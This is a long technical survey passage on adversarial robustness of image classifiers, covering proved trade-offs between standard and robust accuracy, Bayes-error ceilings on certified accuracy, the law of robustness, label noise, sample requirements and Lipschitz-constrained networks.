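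Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 3/√d, or 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51 per cent of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87 per cent of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.13 per cent of the time. The attacker cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, which would require a change of more than 1. With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95 per cent accuracy, both standard and robust.

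No classifier can combine the strengths of these two. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then under any ℓ∞ attack with a radius of at least 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p).

The proof compares two cases in which the classifier receives inputs with the same distribution. In the first, the input is unperturbed but the strong feature has the wrong sign, which happens 5 per cent of the time. If the label is +1, for example, the strong feature is −1 and the weak features have mean +η. In the second, the label is −1 and the strong feature is correctly −1, but an attacker adds 2η to each weak feature, which shifts their mean from −η to +η. The classifier's outputs therefore have the same distribution in both cases, although the correct labels are opposite.

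A classifier with 99 per cent standard accuracy is wrong on at most a fifth of the misleading inputs, even if it makes all its mistakes there. Under attack, it is then right on at most a fifth of the inputs whose strong feature is correct. These make up 95 per cent of all inputs, so its robust accuracy is at most 19 per cent. The limit would be lower if it made some of its mistakes on other unperturbed inputs. The same calculation gives the limit for other levels of standard accuracy.

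| Standard accuracy (%) | Highest possible robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 95 | 95 |
| 96 | 76 |
| 98 | 38 |
| 99 | 19 |
| 99.9 | 1.9 |

Each point of standard accuracy above 95 per cent lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. This matches the strong form of Goodhart's law, with standard accuracy as the measure. Neither more data nor a larger network would raise the limit. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that ordinary training produces the fragile solution. When the weak features are slightly stronger, a support vector machine with a weight vector of length 1, trained on the full distribution, has a standard accuracy above 99 per cent and a robust accuracy below 1 per cent. Adversarial training puts all the weight on the strong feature.

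Their experiments on images show a similar pattern. A ResNet trained normally on CIFAR-10 had a standard accuracy of 92.2 per cent, but its accuracy fell to 1 per cent under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 2/255. Adversarial training at that radius gave a standard accuracy of 89.6 per cent and 69.9 per cent under attack. At 8/255, the figures were 79.6 and 41.9 per cent. These networks learned from a finite training set, so the experiment can't show that the loss of standard accuracy would persist with unlimited data.

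### Exact results for Gaussian classes

The problem with one strong feature was designed to produce a conflict. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, study a more standard one. Two classes have normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same standard deviation, 1, in every direction. A share π of the inputs belongs to the positive class. For ℓ2 attacks with a radius ε smaller than ‖μ‖, they prove that the most robust classifier predicts the positive class when

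(1 − ε/‖μ‖) · (x·μ) > q/2, where q = ln((1 − π)/π).

Setting ε to zero gives the Bayes classifier. The attack has the same effect as moving each class mean a distance ε towards the other, and the lowest robust error equals the Bayes error for these closer classes.

If the classes are equally common, q is zero and both classifiers predict according to the sign of x·μ, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, its standard error is 15.9 per cent and its robust error is 30.9 per cent.

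The best boundary moves if one class is rarer than the other. The more the classes overlap, the less informative the input is about the label, and the more weight the classifier should give to how common each class is. The values below are calculated from the formulas, with the same mean and radius and 20 per cent of inputs positive. The threshold is the boundary's position along the line through the two means.

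| Classifier | Threshold | Standard error (%) | Robust error (%) | Positive inputs classified correctly without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.69 | 11.2 | 20.8 | 62 |
| Most robust | 1.39 | 13.7 | 18.6 | 35 |
| Always negative | none | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Under attack, the most accurate classifier does slightly worse than one that ignores the input. The most robust classifier loses 2.5 points of standard accuracy but gains 2.2 points of robust accuracy. The loss is entirely in the rare positive class, where it correctly classifies only 35 per cent of inputs instead of 62 per cent.

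Using a deep network would not remove this trade-off. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier there is a linear one whose standard and robust errors are both no higher. An attack effectively extends the region of misclassified inputs by ε in every direction. The proof uses the fact that, among all regions with the same probability under a normal distribution, one with a flat boundary gains the least probability from this expansion.

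When a third class lies between the other two, a small change in how common the classes are can determine whether the most robust classifier ever predicts the middle one. If the region for the middle class is narrower than 2ε, every input in it is within ε of a boundary, so no prediction there is stable. It also makes nearby inputs from the outer classes easier to attack. The most robust classifier of this type therefore either gives the middle class a region wider than 2ε or never predicts it. In one example, the middle class makes up 30 per cent of inputs, and never predicting it still gives a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier.

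The trade-off for ℓ∞ attacks remains even when the classes are equally common. The best linear classifier against these attacks reduces each coordinate of the mean by ε and ignores any coordinate smaller than ε. Suppose the mean has one coordinate of 2 and 10,000 coordinates of 0.03, and ε is 0.06. The classifier with the highest standard accuracy uses all the coordinates. Its standard accuracy is 99.98 per cent, but its robust accuracy is only 8 per cent. Using only the large coordinate lowers standard accuracy to 97.7 per cent and raises robust accuracy to 97.4 per cent.

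Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) also find trade-offs even with unlimited data and computation, in *Fundamental tradeoffs in distributionally adversarial training*. They study linear classifiers for Gaussian classes with correlated features, and two regression problems. They limit the attacker's average squared perturbation, so the attacker can move some inputs much further than others. Their curves therefore do not directly describe robustness at a fixed radius.

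### Classes that lie far apart

All these trade-offs arise only when classes overlap or lie close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real images meet this condition. In each of four data sets, they measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Twice the usual attack radius |
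|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Two images with different labels conflict only if they are within twice the attack radius of each other. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between differently labeled images, both within the training set and between the training and test sets, and both distances were larger than that in every data set they tested. They left out a few duplicate or very noisy images, including three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN.

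Yang and colleagues prove that if all possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and stable for any perturbation shorter than r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. A perturbation shorter than r leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

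Their experiments show that those methods leave room for improvement. An adversarially trained network classified about 93 per cent of CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 44 per cent of test images. On SVHN, combining TRADES with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, raised accuracy under attack from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent and standard accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent. Because both measures improved, the network trained without dropout had not reached a limit set by the data.

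The distances are weaker evidence, because a sample can look well separated even when the underlying classes overlap. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the earlier problem with 10,000 weak features and an attack radius of 0.06. For two examples with different labels, the difference in any one weak feature has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The ℓ∞ distance between them is at least the largest of 10,000 such differences, so the chance that the sample contains even one such pair less than 4 apart is below one in a billion. The sample would pass Yang and colleagues' test by a factor of more than 30, yet no classifier with 99 per cent standard accuracy could have a robust accuracy above 19 per cent.

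The test fails here because an attacker only has to move an input into a region where the other class is more common, not turn it into a specific example from that class. In high dimensions, that region can be nearby even when all the sampled points are far away. Someone who knew all the labels could build a robust classifier for any fixed, well-separated sample, but it might fail on new inputs.

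Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, whereas their theorem concerns whole distributions. They argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets. They also correctly point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' problem are not separated. But distances between sampled images cannot show which of the two descriptions fits photographs better.

### How far the boundary has to move

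Even when classes overlap, the most robust classifier may closely resemble the most accurate one. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound the distance between the regions that the two classifiers assign to a class. Their analysis covers two classes and classifiers of any shape. They assume that the density of each class varies continuously and doesn't change too abruptly near the Bayes boundary, and that the difference between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary.

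Within any bounded part of the input space, the distance is then at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners, or a constant times ε if it is smooth. This holds for attacks in any norm, as long as smoothness is defined suitably for that norm.

The proof shows that a classifier whose boundary is too far from the Bayes boundary cannot be the most robust. Suppose its positive region extends a distance D into an area where the negative class is more common. Removing a ball of radius about D/2 from that region corrects more answers than it spoils, and the net gain per unit of volume is proportional to D. The removal also creates new boundary that an attacker can exploit, which causes a loss per unit of volume proportional to ε/D. If D is much larger than √ε, the gain exceeds the loss. When the Bayes boundary is smooth, a larger ball fits, with a radius that does not depend on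 D. The loss is then proportional to ε, so D cannot be much larger than ε for the most robust classifier.

The Gaussian example with 20 per cent positive inputs follows the rule for smooth boundaries. The threshold moves by 0.007 for a radius of 0.01 and by 0.077 for a radius of 0.1. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). With 3,072 dimensions, that factor is 0.999 even for a radius of 0.01, so the bound was almost uninformative for images. The new exponents do not depend on the dimension, although the constants can.

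Even a small shift in the boundary can substantially reduce accuracy if many inputs lie near it, so a limit on how far the boundary moves doesn't limit how much accuracy is lost. The problem with 10,000 weak features illustrates this, although the theorem doesn't cover it because the strong feature takes only two values. A typical input is only about 0.03 from the most accurate classifier's boundary in the ℓ∞ norm, because changing every weak feature by that amount brings their average to zero. Moving the boundary by less than the attack radius of 0.06 can therefore change the answer for a large share of inputs.

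Tsipras and colleagues' limit of 19 per cent applies to every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers and contrast it with their own, which concerns flexible ones. The two results therefore differ in what they assume about the data and in how they measure accuracy.

| Work | Assumption about the data | Consequence for the best possible classifiers |
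|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Many weak features that an attack can reverse, and one imperfect strong feature | Near-perfect accuracy rules out robustness |
| Dobriban and colleagues | Two Gaussian classes with equal spread in all directions, ℓ2 attacks | A trade-off exists only if one class is more common |
| Yang and colleagues | All possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart | One classifier is perfectly accurate and robust for perturbations shorter than r |
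| Morris and colleagues | Overlapping classes whose densities vary smoothly and differ clearly away from the boundary | The most robust boundary stays close to the most accurate one |

The theorems of Tsipras and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues are compatible, because no data set can satisfy the assumptions of both. The factual disagreement is about whether high accuracy on real images depends on features that a small perturbation can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues concede that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a particular benchmark, but they add that today's networks may still get part of their accuracy from such features. If so, robust training would make those networks less accurate.

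### A ceiling from uncertain labels

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) tried to calculate the limit directly for real images. They estimated that no classifier could exceed 67.49 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The best published result had risen from 53.89 per cent in 2017 to 62.84 per cent in 2023, which suggested that little room for progress remained.

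The argument starts from images whose correct label is uncertain, such as a blurry photo of an animal that could be a cat or a dog. Zhang and Sun cite a relabelling project in which more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images involved had no single agreed label. Robustness requires each input to share its label with every point within a given radius. Zhang and Sun model this by blurring each class, spreading every input evenly over the points within that radius. They prove that blurring can never reduce the Bayes error, and in a synthetic data set of two interlocking crescents it increased the error from 8.54 to 9.24 per cent.

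The ceiling is the share of blurred inputs that lie on the correct side of the best boundary between the blurred classes and more than ε away from it. For the crescents, the ceiling is 85.72 per cent, and a network with certified training reached 84.24 per cent.

Later certified results for CIFAR-10 are still below the ceiling. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT network reaches 65.08 per cent at the same radius, 2.4 points short.

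However, the ceiling should apply to robust accuracy whether or not the robustness can be proved, and some accuracies measured under attack exceed it. The adversarially trained network in Tsipras and colleagues' experiment classified 69.9 per cent of images correctly at this radius, and the one in Mao and colleagues' benchmark 72.4 per cent. A stronger attack might lower these figures, so they don't refute the ceiling, but it would have to succeed on about another 5 per cent of all images to bring the higher figure below the ceiling of 67.49 per cent.

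The formula can also put the ceiling too low. For two equally common Gaussian classes with means 1 and −1 on a line and a radius of 0.5, it limits robust accuracy to 68.4 per cent. The exact optimum from Dobriban and colleagues' theorem is 69.1 per cent, and a simple linear classifier reaches it with an exact certificate. The formula's limit is too low because it blurs the inputs and then also removes a band of width ε, which partly counts the perturbation twice. The error is small in this example, but it means the result isn't a strict upper bound.

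For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun's method of estimating the class densities probably matters more. A blur of 2/255 can make two images overlap only if they are within 0.016 of each other, but the closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart. The overlap must therefore come from the density estimate, which spreads each image over a wider region to fill the gaps between samples. With 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions, it is hard to tell from the data how wide that region should be. The figure of 67.49 per cent is a rough estimate that depends on the width chosen, and a higher certified accuracy would not be surprising.

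Zhang and Sun also calculate a stricter limit, which requires the classifier to give every neighbouring input its own true label. Gaussian classes overlap everywhere, so no classifier has any robust accuracy under this definition. The result for the crescents fell from 84.24 per cent to almost zero. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) relaxes the usual requirement, so that a prediction must stay the same under most perturbations but not all. Uncertain labels still limit the achievable accuracy, but the limit corresponds to worst-case robustness within a much smaller radius.

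## How many examples and parameters a stable fit needs

Even when a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, fit and stability can conflict when the training set is finite. The model may have too few parameters to fit every example smoothly, or the examples may contain too little information to identify the robust classifier. For CIFAR-10, the evidence suggests that a shortage of examples matters more than a shortage of parameters.

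### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate a model's size to the smoothest fit it can achieve. They consider n examples in d dimensions with noisy labels. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known, so a model can push its average squared error below σ² only by fitting noise. If a model with p parameters gets its training error below σ² by an amount γ, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

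L ≥ constant · (γ/σ) · √(nd/p).

About n parameters are generally enough to fit n numbers, but a smooth fit takes about nd, where d is the dimension of each input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 dimensions each, so nd is about 154 million. For a model with p parameters, √(nd/p) is about 10 when p is 1.5 million and about 1 when p is 150 million.

The proof starts with a single function f and random labels of +1 or −1. The main assumption about the inputs is isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average on almost all inputs, with typical deviations of about L/√d. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere both satisfy it when scaled to a length of about 1. For d = 3,072 and L = 1, the typical deviation is 0.018, so f cannot often be near +1 and also often near −1. For at least one of the two labels, the chance of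 fitting an example is at most of order exp(−d/L²). The chance of fitting all n examples is then at most of order exp(−nd/L²).

A model with p bounded parameters contains roughly e^p distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

The result requires noisy labels. If each label were the first coordinate of x, a tiny linear model would fit every example with L = 1. The amount of noise also matters, because an exact fit has γ = σ², so γ/σ equals σ. If 1 per cent of labels are flipped at random, σ is about 0.2, and the two CIFAR-10 figures fall from 10 and 1 to about 2 and 0.2.

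Bubeck and Sellke also show that nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit. Random points in high dimensions are far apart, so a model can place a smooth bump of the right sign on each training example. Storing the n positions and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, and the resulting function has a bounded Lipschitz constant. But having enough parameters for a smooth fit doesn't ensure robust accuracy. This function is useless as a classifier because almost every new input lies outside all the bumps and gets a score of zero.

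### How much the law restricts image classifiers

The law describes how the Lipschitz constant scales but gives little information about its value for a given network. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives a version with explicit constants. For 1.5 million parameters and the CIFAR-10 dimensions, its guaranteed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.01, compared with about 10 if the constants are ignored.

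Even a constant of 10 would allow the certificates that researchers usually seek. Suppose pixel values between 0 and 1 varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. An image would then be a distance of about 14 from the average image, so a constant of 10 for inputs of length 1 would correspond to 0.73 per unit of distance between images. Where the score is +1 or −1, the certified radius could be as large as 1.4, ten times the common ℓ2 benchmark radius of 36/255 (0.14). Real pixels are strongly correlated, which weakens the law's lower bound further.

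Experiments confirm that a lack of capacity isn't the obstacle at these radii. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for 3,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. One network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1, but its certified accuracy on test images was much lower.

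Bubeck and Sellke offer a more optimistic but, they say, highly speculative reading of the law. In earlier adversarial training on MNIST, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to about 3 million. If the digits effectively occupy 15 to 150 dimensions instead of 784, the law suggests that a robust fit needs one to ten million parameters, and similar reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion for ImageNet. These predictions depend heavily on the estimate of effective dimension. The MNIST experiments also measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while the law concerns training error and ℓ2 smoothness.

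### Versions with other assumptions

The original theorem requires weights that grow no faster than a power of n and d, and Bubeck and Sellke show that some three-layer networks with unbounded weights violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks however large their weights are. If such a network has m neurons and fits n noisy examples, its Lipschitz constant L must be at least of order √(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor. A smooth fit to 50,000 noisy examples therefore needs on the order of 50,000 neurons.

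Shmalo's proof uses the kinks where neurons switch on. At a typical point on one neuron's kink, all the other neurons are locally linear, so the jump in slope depends only on that neuron. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can jump by at most 2L, so the same function can be written with bounded weights, however large the original weights were.

Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, replace the parameter count with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random labels. For a two-layer network with k neurons, output weights of total ℓ2 length at most A and input weights of length at most B per neuron, they prove

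L ≥ (constant / AB) · √(n/k).

The limits on the weights also keep L below AB√k, so this formula does not show that smaller weights make a fit less smooth. If A and B are small enough, the two bounds contradict each other and no network in the set fits the data, which is the underfitting that a strong weight penalty causes.

For deeper networks in which the absolute values of the weights into each neuron sum to at most B, Husain and Balle's bound is of order √(n/(2B)^(2D)), where D is the number of layers. With B = 1 and 50,000 examples, the bound falls to about 1 at eight layers. Adding layers can therefore weaken the bound even when B stays fixed.

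The bound also depends on what is assumed about the inputs. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a bound of order n^(1/d) for any bounded distribution, but for CIFAR-10 this is only 1.004. Peter covers inputs with more frequent extreme values than a Gaussian distribution. The original rate holds as long as a measure of the model's complexity is at most 61n, which for 50,000 examples limits the model to fewer than 800,000 parameters. For larger models, the proved minimum eventually falls to order n√d/p. By that formula, a constant of 1 would require only about 2.8 million parameters instead of 154 million. Peter constructs inputs for which this weaker bound is of the right order, but only when the complexity measure is more than about 268 million times the number of examples.

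None of these laws applies directly to classification, where rescaling the scores changes L but not the predictions. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead of L. They prove that if a classifier from a finite set has a training error below the lowest error rate achievable on new data, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the set. When p is close to n, the average distance is at most about 1/√d.

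They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each classified at least 99 per cent of its training images correctly. Wider networks had larger average distances as estimated by attacks. For eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, the average score margin divided by an upper estimate of L also rose with width, so the improvement also appeared in a measure that doesn't rely on attacks. Test accuracy for these networks was only about 50 per cent, so the result is weak evidence about good image classifiers.

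Having many parameters may still not be enough for a stable fit. Peter cites work by Simone Bombari and co-workers on networks whose first layer is random and fixed. By their measure of sensitivity, these networks stay fragile no matter how many parameters they have.

### Wrong labels and the regions around them

Label noise can also make a classifier fragile, because a model that fits a mislabelled example gives the wrong answer there. Suppose the inputs form 100 equally common clusters, each with one correct label, and the training set has 500 examples from each. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the chance that a cluster has no wrong label is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. An attacker who can move an input anywhere within its cluster can therefore fool any classifier that fits the training set perfectly on about 99 per cent of inputs. Standard accuracy can still be 100 per cent,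 since the classifier may be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this argument for data concentrated in a modest number of small balls, each containing a single class. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) removes the assumptions about the balls. If N balls of half the attack radius can cover all the inputs and a share η of labels is wrong, then every classifier that perfectly fits roughly (8N/η) · log N training examples is vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs.

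In high dimensions, N is so large that the guarantee loses its practical value. For an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.2 on MNIST, the number of balls needed to cover all possible images has more than 500 digits. Paleka and Sanyal show that no general theorem can do much better. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where d is large, they construct a classifier that fits 1.01^d noisy examples and is still robust on almost all inputs. When d is 3,072, that is about 19 trillion examples. The classifier stays robust because the mislabelled points are so far apart that hardly any new input lies near one.

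Real networks are much more fragile than this. When Sanyal and colleagues randomised some of the MNIST labels and trained a network to convergence, its error under attack rose sharply with the share of random labels, while its ordinary test error rose much more slowly. The explanation must involve how networks fit wrong labels, or special structure in the images. Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling mistakes did less harm than random errors at the same rate, so experiments with random labels may exaggerate the problem in ordinary data sets.

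In a simpler experiment, Sanyal and colleagues generated 4,000 examples by adding noise to one image of a zero and one of a one, then flipped some labels. After 20 iterations, the network had learned a good boundary but had not fitted the flipped labels. By iteration 160 it had fitted them, and attacks succeeded far more often, mostly by moving inputs towards mislabelled examples of the other class. Stopping earlier would have avoided this damage, which is good evidence for the strong form of Goodhart's law with the ordinary training loss as the measure.

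Adversarial training only partly prevents a network from fitting wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15 per cent of the MNIST training images, which should make about 8,100 labels wrong. An ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels, so it still fitted most of the wrong labels.

### Why robustness takes more examples

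Even with correct labels, identifying a robust classifier can take more data than identifying an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for two Gaussian classes in d dimensions with means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d and the standard deviation in each direction is of order d^(1/4). A single example is enough for 99 per cent standard accuracy. For robustness to ℓ∞ attacks of radius ε, order ε²√d examples are enough, and every learning method needs at least order ε²√d / log d.

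The classifier's weights are the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and the standard deviation is 5. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise, but the errors in different coordinates largely cancel on a new input, so standard accuracy is above 99.9 per cent. An ℓ∞ attacker can make all these errors push in the same direction, and at radius 0.25 robust accuracy is only about 50 per cent. Averaging three examples raises robust accuracy to about 99 per cent.

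The gap grows with the dimension, but here it amounts to two extra examples, so the theorem doesn't explain why image classifiers seem to need so much more data. The gap also depends on the model. Schmidt and colleagues study a similar problem in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to +1 or −1 needs only one. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, and a rounding layer reduced the amount of data needed for robust training on that dataset.

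Prach and Lampert construct a problem with a far larger gap. In the version for 50,000 training examples, each input is a corner of a 22-dimensional cube plus one extra coordinate of tiny size. Each corner has a random label, and the sign of the extra coordinate always matches it. A linear classifier that reads only this coordinate has 100 per cent standard accuracy, but an attacker can defeat it by setting the coordinate to zero. A table listing each corner's label would be perfectly robust. But the cube has 4.2 million corners and the training set covers at most 1.2 per cent of them, so no learning method can exceed 50.6 per cent robust accuracy on average over the random labels.

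CIFAR-10 partly resembles this problem. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them.

| Components kept | Share of variance (%) | Test accuracy of an ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72 | 43 |
| All but the first 512 | 2 | 85 |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02 | 39 |

The directions with the most variation predict the class of a new image poorly, although networks could use them to fit the training set almost perfectly. Directions with very little variation can provide most of the accuracy. If pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the last 1,024 components contribute a length of only about 0.2, so a perturbation of length 0.14 can erase most of that signal. This supports Tsipras and colleagues' suggestion that networks can gain accuracy from features that a small attack reverses,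 though it doesn't show how much ordinary networks rely on them.

### Robust training with few examples

Robust training on a small data set can also lower standard accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks of radius 1. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered its accuracy on clean training images from 99.98 to 86.03 per cent and its test accuracy from 95.25 to 81.62 per cent. The training images it got wrong tended to be unusual members of their class, which a network can classify correctly only by memorising. A rare kind of cat looks much like a mislabelled image, but similar cats also appear in the test set, so failing to fit the rare training images lowers test accuracy.

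Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) show in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that robust training can hurt generalization even when it fits every example and every label is correct. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with answer 1. The shortest weight vector that fits it is (0, 0, 1). Robust training adds a perturbed copy, (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1, and the shortest weight vector that fits both is (½, ½, 1). If the second feature has a variance of 10 and the others a variance of 1, the expected squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 2.75. The error rises because the added example fixes only the sum of the first two weights, and splitting that sum equally puts too much weight on the second feature, which varies most.

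Unlabelled inputs can determine that division because they show how much each feature varies. Robust self-training labels extra inputs with the ordinary model, then fits a robust model whose predictions on them stay close to those labels. In the example, the fit becomes (10/11, 1/11, 1), and the error falls to 0.09. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* proves that in linear regression this method achieves the lowest possible robust error without raising the standard error above that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with extra unlabelled images, the method had lower standard and robust errors than adversarial training at every training-set size tested.

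More labelled data usually narrows the gap in standard accuracy, as in Raghunathan and colleagues' examples, but not always. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies problems in which extra examples can make a robustly trained model less accurate on unperturbed inputs.

### When perfect robust training accuracy is not enough

An obvious remedy is to minimise the robust error on the training set directly. The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, if this number is finite and there are enough examples, the classifier with the lowest training error is nearly as accurate as the best one in the set. In 2019, Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that this guarantee fails for robust error, even when the VC dimension is only 1.

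A simplified version of the construction has 300 widely separated inputs, all positive. Every candidate classifier labels them all correctly but has a flaw near each of 100 of them, meaning a point within the attack radius that it labels negative. There is one candidate for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two candidates share a flawed point. The data come from 200 of the inputs, so the candidate whose flaws all lie near the other 100 is perfectly robust.

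Suppose the training set contains 100 different inputs. Minimising robust training error rules out every candidate with a flaw near one of them, but many candidates remain. The chosen candidate has 100 flaws spread over the 200 unseen inputs, and the learner cannot tell from the data which of those inputs can occur. On average, 50 of the flaws fall near inputs that do occur, so the robust error is 25 per cent despite perfect robust training accuracy. When such problems of every size are combined, no fixed number of examples is enough.

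A learner that may go outside the candidate set can answer "positive" everywhere and make no errors. Montasser and colleagues prove that some such learner succeeds for every set with finite VC dimension. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that robustness may require a different class of models from the one that suffices for standard accuracy. The construction is artificial, though, and it doesn't show that neural networks fail for this reason.

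### Robust overfitting and the value of more data

Deep networks show a large gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47 per cent of attacked test images correctly. Its standard test accuracy was about 87 per cent, so the failure to generalise was mostly in robustness.

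In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed that the gap can widen because robust test accuracy declines during adversarial training, which they called robust overfitting. The loss on attacked training images kept falling while performance on attacked test images got worse, and stopping earlier gave a more robust network. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law for the attacked training loss, as in Donhauser and colleagues' linear classifiers. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping can also avoid their law of robustness, which applies only once a model has fitted part of the noise.

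Smoothness doesn't prevent a gap between robust training error and test error when a function fits noisy labels. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a function with Lipschitz constant L that fits the training labels exactly has a robust training error of at most (Lε)² under perturbations of size up to ε. Its test error is at least σ², the variance of the label noise, because the test labels contain the same kind of noise. If 10 per cent of labels of +1 and −1 are flipped at random, σ² is 0.36. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the squared error is then at most 0.01 on attacked training examples and at least 0.36 on test examples.

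Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data size by training 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. More computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. After long enough training, convolutional and fully connected networks performed about equally well, which suggests that architecture mattered less than data.

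At that rate, raising certified accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent would take six doublings of the training set, from 50,000 images to 3.2 million. The true number is probably higher, because on MNIST the gains shrank as accuracy approached 100 per cent. The extra images could include generated ones, since Prach and Lampert found that the trend continued when they added images in the style of CIFAR-10 from a generative model.

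Brian Bartoldson and co-workers fitted a scaling law for accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks in 2024. According to Prach and Lampert, Bartoldson's group concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with the methods of the time would take far more computation than training a recent large language model.

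## Networks built with a fixed Lipschitz constant

A developer can choose an architecture whose Lipschitz constant can't exceed 1, however it is trained, instead of penalising large weights. The ℓ2 certificate is then the logit margin divided by √2, which takes a single run of the network to compute. But in 2018, Todd Huster and co-workers argued that Lipschitz-based methods are limited in what they can represent, which might keep them from performing well on harder problems.

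### Keeping every layer at 1

A network with common activation functions such as ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if every linear layer's spectral norm is at most 1. Robustness certificates based on this bound assume exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) shows that rounding errors can make some of them false.

Capping the spectral norm makes a certificate valid but doesn't ensure that it is useful. Ten layers in a row that each have singular values of 1 and 0.5, and stretch the same directions, shrink changes in the weaker direction about a thousandfold. The score then hardly changes along that direction, so the margin can be tiny even if the decision boundary is far away. The gradients used in training shrink too. To avoid this, *LipSSD* (2026), which applies the method to object detection, keeps all the singular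 values close to 1. A square matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is called orthogonal, and it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length.

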